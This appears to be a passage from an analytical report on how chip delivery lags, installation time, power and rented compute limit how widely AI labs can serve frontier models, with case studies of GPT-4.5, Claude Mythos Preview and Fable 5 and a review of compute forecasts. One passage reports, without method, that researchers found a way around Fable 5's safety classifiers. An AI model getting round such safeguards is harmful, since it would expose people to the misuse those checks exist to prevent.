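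A reasonable estimate is that about half of a leading lab's accelerators serve users, with a plausible range from one-third to two-thirds. The range is a judgement from weak evidence. Training frontier models should put the share below the industry figure, but user demand raises it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's measures of token demand were growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. The share can also change within days when a large training run ends.

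Moving chips from other uses to serving users can add as much serving capacity as several months of deliveries. If a lab raises the share of its computing power that serves users from 40% to 60%, its serving capacity rises by half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power has recently grown roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a lab would need about three and a half months to gain as much from new chips.

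Which chips serve users can matter even more. Suppose a lab has 100,000 GB300s and 100,000 H200s, and uses one group to serve users and the other for research. At AgentPerf's rates, the GB300s could serve 5.75 million agents at once and the H200s only 140,000. Better software for the H200 would narrow that gap, but a lab that kept its newest chips for training and served users with its oldest would still have far less serving capacity than you would expect from its chip count.

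## Whether hardware lags decide which models are widely served

A lab that is short of chips might have to hold back a finished model until more arrive. In 2025 and 2026, shortages mostly limited how much people could use the newest models, and rarely kept a model from the public. OpenAI planned to make ordinary ChatGPT subscribers wait about a week for GPT-4.5 because it had run out of GPUs. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 mainly because of the risk of misuse. Two months later, it released a model of the same class to the public, then limited its use because it was short of capacity.

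The argument that hardware decides which models are widely served has four premises:

1. The cost of serving a model widely is the number of users, times the tokens each one needs, times the cost per token.
2. Labs can serve the largest models at an acceptable speed and price only on new accelerators.
3. Those accelerators arrive late and gradually.
4. Labs cannot close the gap by other means.

If all four claims are true, some models will stay restricted until the hardware arrives. The cost formula is simple arithmetic, and new chips do arrive gradually. But labs can serve large models on older chips at a higher cost, and they have several ways to find more capacity. The argument is therefore a better explanation for high prices, usage limits and short delays than for outright restriction.

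### Internal use, limited release and mass release

A lab can use a model for its own research long before it can serve the model to everyone, because the two need very different numbers of chips. Suppose a lab's staff run 50,000 AI agents at once, a limited release to selected organizations means 200,000 agents, and a mass release means 10 million. In AgentPerf's tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 could serve 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4. At those rates the lab would need:

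| Level of deployment | Agents at once | GB300 GPUs | H200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 50,000 | 870 | 36,000 |
| Limited release | 200,000 | 3,500 | 143,000 |
| Mass release | 10 million | 174,000 | 7.1 million |

The numbers of agents are illustrative, and a larger model would need more of either chip. About a dozen GB300 racks would be enough for the staff, so a lab could start using a demanding model internally with some of the first racks it receives. The mass release would need about 2,400 racks and around half a gigawatt of site power. On H200s, it would need more chips than the 4 million Hoppers Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Better software would reduce the H200 figures, but even with a fourfold improvement, the mass release would still need 1.8 million H200s.

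Research already takes most of at least one leading lab's computing budget. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers. For a leading lab, it had seemed plausible that serving used one-third to two-thirds of accelerators. A lab may pay more for some chips than for others, so shares of spending and of chips can differ, but Anthropic's share was probably near or below the bottom of that range.

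A model's effects on AI research can therefore begin well before its public release. A forecaster estimating when a model starts speeding up a lab's own work should look at the first few racks of a new chip generation. Total serving capacity matters more for effects on the wider economy.

### What wide service costs

The cost of wide service follows a simple formula:

cost = users × tokens per user × cost per token

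None of the three quantities is fixed. The number of tokens varies most, because an agent working through a long task reads far more text than a chatbot answering a question. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a question and an answer of 500 tokens each cost three cents, so $20, the monthly price of ChatGPT Plus, would pay for about 670 such exchanges. The median request in AgentX's tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 input tokens. At Fable 5's prices, $20 would pay for the input alone of about 23 requests that size.

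Real agents cost less than this because the system can reuse stored context, and list prices also include the seller's margin. Still, the difference is large enough that a lab could afford to offer all its subscribers a model for chat but not for unlimited agent work.

Cost per token can also mislead, because a better model may need fewer tokens to finish a task. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models, but the company argues that customers pay less per task, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That would be true if Fable 5 needed less than half as many tokens. Anthropic was promoting the model when it made this claim, and the saving surely varies by task.

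### GPT-4.5's staged release

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a chip shortage delaying a release. When OpenAI launched the model in February 2025, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it in ChatGPT. TechPowerUp reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a giant, expensive model" and wrote that the company was "out of GPUs". He said OpenAI had wanted to launch it to Plus subscribers at the same time, but would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and give them access then.

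OpenAI already had those GPUs and only needed to install them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-4.5 to Pro users only*. In the preceding weeks, ChatGPT users had noticed slow responses from GPT-4o, an older model, which supports Altman's account of a general shortage. The planned delay was short because the long stages, manufacturing and delivery, were already complete.

GPT-4.5's price limited its use for longer. Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'* reported that OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens. At that rate, $20 would buy about 130,000 output tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, if the input were free.

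GPT-4.5 did not become a mass-market model even as more hardware became available. In April 2025, OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its developer API. It did so in July, less than five months after releasing GPT-4.5, though some ChatGPT subscribers kept access for longer. Blackwell deliveries were growing quickly during those months, but OpenAI chose to use its chips for other models. A model that is too expensive to serve widely may therefore stay restricted until a better or cheaper one replaces it, even if new hardware arrives first.

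### Whether the largest models need new chips

The release of GPT-4.5 also suggests that a very large model can be served without the newest accelerators. Blackwell did not make up half of Nvidia's installed base until about the third quarter of 2025, so OpenAI probably served GPT-4.5 largely on Hopper chips. It could serve the model this way only at a high price and to a limited number of people.

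The premise is more convincing for agents and other uses that need fast answers and long contexts, where an older chip may be too slow to serve even one user. New chips can also serve users so much more cheaply that using old ones makes no commercial sense. But older chips remain useful for smaller models, slower services and research, and using them for this work frees newer chips for the most demanding models.

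Epoch AI has measured how long chips stay useful for training by counting the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It defined a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training computation when published. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven earlier designs, the median was 2.6 years.

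The true figure for recent chips could be higher. Epoch AI left out any design that a lab had used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, because labs might still use it for new ones, and this may exclude the longest-lasting chips. A smaller error makes the figure too high, because labs usually publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. The sample is also small, with only five designs.

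These lifespans are good evidence that labs keep using old accelerators after new ones appear, but they are little help in determining which chips can serve a large model. In training, a lab can make up for slower chips by using more of them or waiting longer. In serving, adding more separate servers does not help a user waiting for an answer if each server is too slow. A single late training run can also extend a design's measured lifespan, even if most chips of that type have moved to other work. A chip can also keep serving smaller models for years after its last frontier training run.

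### How unexpected demand causes shortages

New accelerators arrive late and gradually, and Rubin had still not reached volume by late October 2026. But labs know roughly when new chips are due, and a delay they expect need not hold back a release, because they can train a model small enough to serve on the chips they will have.

Shortages are more likely when deliveries slip or when demand grows faster than the lab planned. Anthropic's revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the second-quarter rate had lasted a year, revenue would have grown 35-fold. The world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, so no lab could have kept up with such demand by buying its usual share of new chips. Revenue is only a rough guide to the computing power customers need, since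 prices and the mix of models also change.

Once demand has exceeded the plan, the long production process prevents a quick correction. If demand jumps to a new level and stays there, the time needed to catch up is

months = 12 × ln(demand ÷ current capacity) ÷ ln(annual growth in capacity)

With capacity growing 4.6-fold a year, a lab whose demand is twice its capacity would catch up in about five and a half months, and one whose demand is three times its capacity would take almost nine. If demand kept growing as fast as capacity, the lab would not catch up without finding chips elsewhere or discouraging use.

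If a lab underestimates demand, hardware lags can force it to ration access for months. How long the shortage lasts depends more on how quickly the lab can get more working capacity than on how long ago Nvidia announced the chip.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5 show how easily a capacity limit can be confused with other restrictions. In 2026, Anthropic limited access to these closely related models at different times for security, legal and capacity reasons:

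| Date in 2026 | Access | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to selected organizations, with priority for defensive cybersecurity | Risk of misuse |
| 9 June | Fable 5 opens to the public; Anthropic plans to remove it from subscriptions on 23 June | Safeguards are ready, but capacity is limited and demand is hard to predict |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone | US export controls |
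| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, with a cap on use within subscriptions | Export controls lifted |
| 20 July | More expensive subscriptions include Fable 5 up to a cap; cheaper ones charge for each use | Demand is higher than expected |

Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offered it only as a "gated research preview", according to AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar abilities to all users once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse.

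Fable 5 was Anthropic's first general release of such a model. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but separate AI classifiers check requests for dangerous uses. When they detect one, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the release's timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in these safeguards.

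Limited capacity may have mattered in April too. According to WaveSpeed, a leaked Anthropic draft described Mythos as expensive to run and said the company was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. Gizmodo argued that limited computing power probably influenced how Anthropic released these models at least as much as safety did. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise safety, since caution sounds better to customers than a shortage of chips.

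But a shortage alone would not explain why Anthropic refused to sell Mythos Preview to the public at a high price. OpenAI had sold GPT-4.5 to the public at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Mythos Preview cost $25 and $125 (Quartz, 2026), so Anthropic could have charged more to limit demand. Instead, it restricted buyers by organization and purpose, which fits the security explanation better.

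The general release would also be hard to explain by new hardware alone. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would have grown only 26% in the two months from April to June. Yet Anthropic charged 60% less for Fable 5 than for Mythos Preview. It had probably made the model cheaper to run, though it may also have accepted a lower margin.

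Security was therefore probably the main reason most people could not use Mythos in April. Anthropic's stated policy would have ruled out a general release without adequate safeguards, even if it had unlimited chips. Once it had safeguards, it released Fable 5 in June despite limited chips, but rationed access.

The suspension on 12 June was caused by a government order, not a lack of capacity. The US government told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the two models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a better classifier. A forecaster who looked only at the dates of public access might wrongly attribute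 the suspension to a chip shortage.

### Prices and usage limits after Fable 5's release

Anthropic rationed Fable 5 from its first day. It expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Developers could buy as much as they wanted through the API at the listed price, but subscribers were due to lose free use within two weeks. Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions again when it had enough capacity.

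After the suspension, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. On 20 July, Anthropic made that cap permanent for its more expensive plans but ended a period of extra usage on all models. Ending the extra usage cut these subscribers' overall limits by 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, so their maximum Fable 5 use also fell by a third. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan received a single $100 credit and then had to pay API prices. At those prices, $100 buys about 110 inputs of the median AgentX request's length, before any discount for repeated text.

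According to Android Authority, Anthropic said that demand had been much higher than expected and that its computing needs were hard to predict. In The Decoder's view, competition also influenced the terms. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions entirely, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed similarly at a third of the cost. Strict limits save capacity, but they are expensive if customers can easily switch to a rival.

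The basic arrangement was still in place in December, after Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that people on the free plan cannot use any Fable model, Pro subscribers pay for each use, and subscribers to the more expensive Max and Ultra plans can use up to half of their weekly limits on Fable. Fable models also use up those limits faster than other Claude models.

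These rules are weaker evidence of a chip shortage than Anthropic's statements in the summer, because a company might keep its best model for paying customers even if it had plenty of chips. Anthropic also temporarily gave subscribers extra Fable usage after launching Fable 5.2, which suggests that it had some capacity to spare. But almost six months after promising to restore Fable to subscriptions as quickly as it could, Anthropic had still not made the model a standard part of the Pro plan again.

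Fable was available to anyone willing to pay in the countries Anthropic served, and a software company could run thousands of Fable agents through the API. People on the free plan had no access. Whether this counts as wide service depends on what a forecast is trying to predict.

### Making models cheaper to serve

Prices and usage limits keep demand within the available capacity, but labs can also get more use from the same chips, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro fits on an eight-GPU H200 server, which has 1,130 GB of memory. At eight bits it would need 1,600 GB. An H100 server has 640 GB, too little for either version.

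Lower precision can make a model less accurate, so labs have to test how far they can reduce precision. It also helps new chips, so it may let older chips serve the model without making them competitive with new ones.

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. Anthropic evidently expects it to work, because Fable 5's safeguards block requests that look like attempts to copy its abilities this way. A lab can also distill its own large model and offer the smaller one to the public. The large model would remain restricted, as the original argument predicts, but the public would get many of its abilities without waiting for new accelerators.

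For many forecasts, the level of performance available to the public matters more than which model provides it. Within weeks of Fable 5's release, GPT-5.6 Sol offered roughly the same performance at a lower price. A forecaster who assumed that the public had to wait for enough hardware to run Fable 5 cheaply would have underestimated how quickly that level of performance would spread.

### Anthropic's rented computing power

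An analyst says in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that a lab short of capacity can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing power. Of these, only buying computing power lets it serve more people, though it can also move its own chips from research to customers. Anthropic kept most of its budget for research, accepting tighter limits on its current models to develop better ones.

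Anthropic also bought more capacity. In the third quarter of 2026 it used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, according to its stock market filing (described in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so short-term capacity made up about half of the cost but less than half of the computing power, because each unit was more expensive.

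The filing does not give the size of the premium. If short-term capacity cost just 13% more than long-term capacity, the extra expense exceeded Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million. The company's $2.0 billion in charges for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss. Its operating margin before stock-based pay and those donations fell from 19% to 15%, which Nolan attributes largely to the expensive short-term capacity. Even at the lower margin, Anthropic could afford to serve more customers than its long-term contracts allowed.

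Much of the rented capacity probably came from SpaceX, whose AI business owns the Colossus data centers in Memphis. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic rents Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power, for $1.25 billion a month. The site has about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, roughly half what a site needs for each Blackwell chip, so most of these GPUs are probably Hoppers. A leading lab was willing to pay that much for older chips that were already running.

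If the fee covers only that site, a year's rent comes to $15 billion. New computing hardware for 300 megawatts would cost about $8 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt. The fee may cover other capacity, so this comparison could exaggerate the premium. But new hardware would also have taken many months to arrive and would have needed a building with power.

Renting affects which models are widely served, because a lab with popular models and enough money can take over capacity from a company that values it less, faster than any supplier can make new accelerators. It does not add to the world's supply of chips, since SpaceX cannot use its GPUs while a lab is renting them.

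Anthropic plans to replace its short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new sites open. By 10 November 2026 its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of this, about 8%, was due in the 12 months after September 2026, so most of these contracts cannot relieve a shortage soon.

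Epoch AI thinks money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast the leading labs' computing power grows. Broadcom and Google, which profit when more TPUs go into service, have agreed to absorb part of the losses on some projects if Anthropic or its data center partner Fluidstack stops paying. This support lets the projects borrow more cheaply, but it does not help suppliers make chips or build data centers any faster.

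Some of the planned capacity is also uncertain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that include termination rights or depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027.

Anthropic could lose its SpaceX capacity sooner, because either company can end their two agreements with 90 days' notice. Together, the agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. SpaceX could give notice on the first in January 2027, ending it by early April, and on the second in March, ending it by the end of May. If SpaceX did so before Anthropic's new sites opened, Anthropic might have to tighten its limits on Fable again, even if the global chip supply were still growing.

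## Adjusting compute-based forecasts for the lag

A forecaster estimating serving capacity from chip deliveries has to account for installation time, available power, each chip's output and the share of chips that serves users. The lag affects the level of capacity on a given date more than its growth. If deliveries grow 2.5-fold a year and installation always takes three months, working capacity grows at the same rate but stays about 20% below delivered capacity. A trend based on trained models or running data centers already includes past lags, so subtracting them again makes the forecast too low.

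### A formula for serving capacity

The calculation has three steps. The first counts installed accelerators, the second limits them to the power available, and the third converts the result into output for users:

N(g, t) = sum over all months m up to t of [ D(g, m) × F(g, t − m) ]

c(t) = the smaller of 1 and P(t) ÷ sum over g of [ p(g) × N(g, t) ]

S(t) = c(t) × sum over g of [ u(g, t) × q(g, t) × N(g, t) ]

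| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | A chip generation, such as Hopper or Blackwell |
| t, m | The month of the forecast, and an earlier month of delivery |
| D(g, m) | Accelerators of generation g delivered in month m |
| F(g, k) | Share of accelerators installed and tested within k months of delivery, if the hall is ready |
| N(g, t) | Accelerators of generation g installed by month t |
| P(t) | Site power available in month t |
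| p(g) | Site power needed per accelerator |
| c(t) | Share of installed accelerators that the site can power |
| q(g, t) | Output per accelerator for the chosen model at the required speed |
| u(g, t) | Share of running accelerators assigned to users |
| S(t) | Serving capacity for that model |

Suppose a lab receives 30,000 GB300s in January and 10,000 more each month than the month before, reaching 80,000 in June. None are running in the month they arrive, but 20% are installed after one month, 50% after two, 80% after three and all after four. The halls have 350 megawatts, and each GPU needs 2.5 kilowatts of site power. Half of the running chips serve users, and each can handle 57.5 agents, the rate AgentPerf measured with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the end of June the lab has:

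| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 330,000 GPUs |
| Installed | 154,000 GPUs |
| Powered | 140,000 GPUs |
| Serving users | 70,000 GPUs |
| Serving capacity | 4.0 million agents at once |

Multiplying all 330,000 GPUs by 57.5 would have given 19 million agents. Installation accounts for more of the difference than power does, because this lab received so many of its chips recently.

The formula assumes that a power shortage cuts every chip generation equally, but an operator would probably switch off its oldest chips first. It is also better to calculate the power limit for each company and then add up the results, because one company's spare power doesn't help another whose racks are waiting for power.

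F should cover only the time needed to install racks in a finished hall. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale, with a median of about one quarter. That lag can include rack assembly and waiting for power. A forecaster who uses it for F and also applies the power limit may count the wait for power twice.

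Epoch AI estimated that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second, assuming that all 3.4 million were running and serving users. According to Epoch AI's sales model, about 2.5 million Blackwells had been delivered by October. With a three-month lag, only those would have been running at the end of the year. If half of them served users, the formula would lower the range to between 180 million and 7.4 billion tokens per second.

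Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. After the correction, these Blackwell chips could still meet even the highest estimate if prompts were short, but they could serve slightly less than the lowest estimate if every prompt had 128,000 tokens. Other chips, which supplied about 60% of the world's AI computing power, would have added to this capacity.

### Constant and changing lags

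If deliveries grow by a factor of G each year and the lag is L months, working capacity is a fixed fraction of the capacity delivered:

working capacity ÷ delivered capacity = G^(−L/12)

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Juniewicz and You (2026), gives a G of 2.5, based on the computing power of chips sold each quarter since 2024. In 2023, G was roughly six. In a later scenario forecast, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, growth in the world's AI computing power slows from 3.4-fold a year historically to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. The main cause in that forecast is a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns.

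| Annual growth | Shortfall with a 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 2.5 times | 20% | 37% | 60% |
| 2.2 times | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 1.25 times | 5% | 11% | 20% |

A constant lag doesn't change the growth rate, because it reduces this year's and next year's working capacity by the same fraction. The lag matters less as growth slows, because a smaller share of all chips is new.

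Serving capacity grows more slowly while the lag is lengthening. If the lag rises from three months to six over a year, operators bring only nine months' worth of growth into service in those 12 months, so capacity grows by a factor of 2.5^(9/12), or about 2.0. If the lag then stays at six months, growth returns to 2.5-fold the next year, but capacity remains about 20% below the path it would have followed. If the lag instead shortened by one month over a year, capacity would grow about 2.7-fold that year.

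The lag also delays the effect of a slowdown in chip deliveries. If deliveries begin to grow more slowly in January and installation takes six months, working capacity keeps growing at the old rate until July. Someone who tracks only data centers already in operation would notice the slowdown six months late.

For a large fleet that grows steadily, a forecaster needs little more than the average lag. If half of all racks start running after one month and half after five, working capacity is about 20% below deliveries, as it would be if every rack took three months. The spread in lags matters more for a new chip generation. Two months after the first deliveries, no racks would be running if each took three months, but with the one- and five-month lags, half of the racks delivered in the first month would already be in use.

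Epoch AI's range of half a quarter to two quarters describes uncertainty about the typical lag. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a lag in that range would leave working capacity 11% to 37% below deliveries.

The growth rate is also uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues report signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Their Nvidia figures end in July 2026, before any Rubin sales, so a forecaster who extrapolates the apparent slowdown might mistake a pause for a lasting trend.

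The total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. That is faster than deliveries have grown recently, because when growth in deliveries slows, growth in the stock takes time to follow. If deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will gradually fall to the same rate.

### How to avoid counting the lag twice

A forecast that extends the growth of running data centers needs no adjustment for installation time, because each data center entered the trend only after its operator had installed the chips. Suppose the world's running AI data centers have 10 gigawatts of power and that total has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Continuing the trend gives 25 gigawatts a year from now. Subtracting six months of growth for installation would wrongly lower the forecast to 16 gigawatts.

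Which corrections a forecast needs depends on the data it starts from:

| Starting data | Delays the data already include | Corrections to make |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train published models | All hardware delays and training time | None |
| Running data centers, or the power a lab says it uses | Manufacturing, installation and power | None |
| Chip sales | Manufacturing and past slips | Installation, and power where it is short |
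| Planned shipping dates | The manufacturing time the company expects | Slips, the ramp, installation and power |
| Orders for chips or components | Few or none | Manufacturing, slips, installation and power |

A trend in running capacity needs an adjustment only if future lags will differ from past ones, and then only for the change. In the example, if the lag rose from three months to six, the forecaster should subtract three months of growth and expect about 20 gigawatts.

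Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power avoids counting the lag twice. OpenAI disclosed that its capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI treats this as power already in use, so it does not reduce the figure to account for installation. It uses the lag only to work out which chips OpenAI was running, since a longer lag means more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Uncertainty about the lag alone could lower the estimated computing power per megawatt by about 17% or raise it by 16%.

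A trend in training can't replace a forecast of wide use, which still needs the formula above.

### Estimating slips from a few generations

A forecast based on a roadmap needs a distribution of possible delays, but Nvidia has released too few chip generations to estimate one well. One of the last three generations had a design fault, which suggests a risk of one in three. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary generation with a fault and one without, which raises the estimate to two in five, or 40%. Under the same assumptions, the 90% range for the true risk is about 10% to 75%.

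Three cases also can't show how long the worst delays last. Blackwell slipped by three to five months, but a fault in the transistors would cost more. These weights are a reasonable starting point for a new generation:

| Outcome | Probability | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| On time or nearly so | 60% | 0–1 month |
| A fault that the designer can correct partway through production | 30% | 3–5 months |
| A fault that requires new wafers from the start | 10% | 7–12 months |

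The average slip is about two and a half months, but a slip of a month or less is most likely. The 10% probability for the worst case is a judgement, because no recent Nvidia generation has had such a fault.

Delays at data centers need separate treatment, because capacity can start running only when both the chips and the site are ready. Suppose the chips have a 40% chance of arriving four months late, and the site has an independent 50% chance of opening three months late. The average delays are 1.6 and 1.5 months. The average delay to the project is 2.5 months, which is longer than either average but shorter than their sum, and the project has a 30% chance of starting on time.

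A fault in a chip's design affects every customer at once, whereas problems with one building's power supply mostly affect that building. In a simulation of world capacity, the forecaster should therefore draw one chip delay for the whole generation and a separate building delay for each site. The building delays largely average out across hundreds of sites, but the chip delay does not.

When the simulation delays a new chip generation, it should also raise D for the old one, because Nvidia sold more Hoppers while Blackwell was late.

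### Scoring the AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, to 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. More efficient chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year, and higher production a factor of 1.65.

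The forecast starts from production, so it needs to allow for installation time, but the yearly table allows for little. The table lists 25 million H100-equivalents produced in 2026 and 40 million available at the end of that year, only 3 million less than the previous total plus the new production. If output rose steadily and chips took three months to start running, about 8 million of the year's chips would not yet be running at the end of December.

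Enough data now exist to check the projections for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by then, and that this was over 60% of the world total, which suggests a total of about 21 million. This check also uses Epoch AI's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025.

| Measure | Dean's projection for 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of the year | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 21 million delivered |
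| Growth in the stock during the year | 2.1 times | About 3 times |
| Computing power of the leading lab | About 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Site power needed for all AI chips | 15 GW | About 30 GW |

The projection for the leading lab starts from the forecast's figure of 460,000 H100s for OpenAI at the end of 2024 and applies Dean's average growth rate of 3.4-fold a year.

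Dean's total of 18 million H100-equivalents was about 14% too low for chips delivered. But with a three-month lag, about 16 million would have been running, so the total was slightly too high for working capacity. Dean underestimated production and left out most of the installation time, and these errors partly cancelled out. The uncertainty in the data is larger than either error. Epoch AI's first public count, in January 2026, was about 15 million.

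The same errors could cancel out again in 2027. If annual deliveries keep growing 2.5-fold from about 14 million chips in 2025, the delivered total will pass 100 million around August 2027, several months earlier than Dean expected. With a lag of three to six months, the number in use will pass 100 million between November 2027 and February 2028, close to Dean's date.

The power projection was much less accurate. Dean expected all AI chips to need half as much power as Epoch AI later estimated for those sold through 2025. Epoch AI also counted more chips, but most of the difference comes from power per H100-equivalent, which is about 1.4 kilowatts in its estimate and 0.8 in Dean's. With Dean's figure, the formula's power limit would allow far too many chips.

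Dean also expected packaging and memory, not wafers, to limit production through 2027. That was right for 2025, but 3 nm wafers were already scarce by late 2026.

Another early forecast was too high. In late 2024, one estimate put Nvidia's 2025 sales at about 5 million Blackwells, but Epoch AI later counted 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of that year, about a third fewer. The estimate relied partly on expected packaging output, and GPUs packaged in the last weeks of 2025 would not have been sold until 2026. Production problems early in 2025 probably also contributed. Since one forecast was too low and the other too high, they don't justify cutting every production forecast by a fixed percentage.

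### The AI Futures Project's timelines

The AI Futures Project has since built a separate model of when AI will reach certain abilities. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

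The AI Futures Project explains that the original model estimates how much "effective compute" the milestone requires. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A hardware delay can therefore postpone the milestone, but by less than the delay itself if algorithms keep improving.

For example, suppose a lab's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year and better algorithms multiply its effective compute by another 3.5. The two contribute almost equally to its growth. If chips arrive three months late but algorithms improve on schedule, the lab reaches any given level of effective compute about six weeks late. If researchers also need the missing chips for experiments, algorithmic progress slows too, and the delay could approach the full three months.

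In November 2026 the project shortened its forecasts sharply, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. That evidence comes from systems already in use, so it needs no adjustment for the time it takes to install new chips. Future research agents will need new chips, but a lab's first few racks can run thousands of agents, so the hardware lag is a weak reason to move the forecast dates later by many months.

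### Time horizons and slower growth in computing power

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) addresses a related question, how slower compute growth would affect AI time horizons. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon as the time humans need for the software tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

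In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic progress, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. If computing power and the time horizon have both grown exponentially, the model implies that their growth rates on a logarithmic scale are proportional, so halving the rate for computing power would halve the rate for the time horizon.

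A partial test of this used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each of which includes models of different sizes trained with similar methods. A single slope relating computing power to time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within the families. But two families are limited evidence, and the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and found that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

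The paper acknowledges that it ignores the time between obtaining computing power and deploying a model. Two things limit the effect of this omission. OpenAI rents most of its chips, so its past spending mostly paid for machines that were already running. The forecast also uses growth rates, which a constant lag doesn't change.

Leaving out the lag could even make the forecast too pessimistic. If a lab needs six months to turn new computing power into a better model, its models keep improving at the old rate for six months after growth in computing power slows. If that growth rate halves, later milestones arrive about six months earlier than forecast. This six-month difference is small compared with the delays the paper found.

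A lengthening lag would have a larger effect. If the lag rose from three to six months over a year, the logarithm of computing power would grow only three-quarters as fast. In the paper's model, the time horizon's doubling time that year would rise from seven months to a little over nine.

Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up its own development without more chips. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI is already accelerating a lab's research, the model may overestimate how much a hardware slowdown would delay progress.

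### When a capability exists and when people can use it

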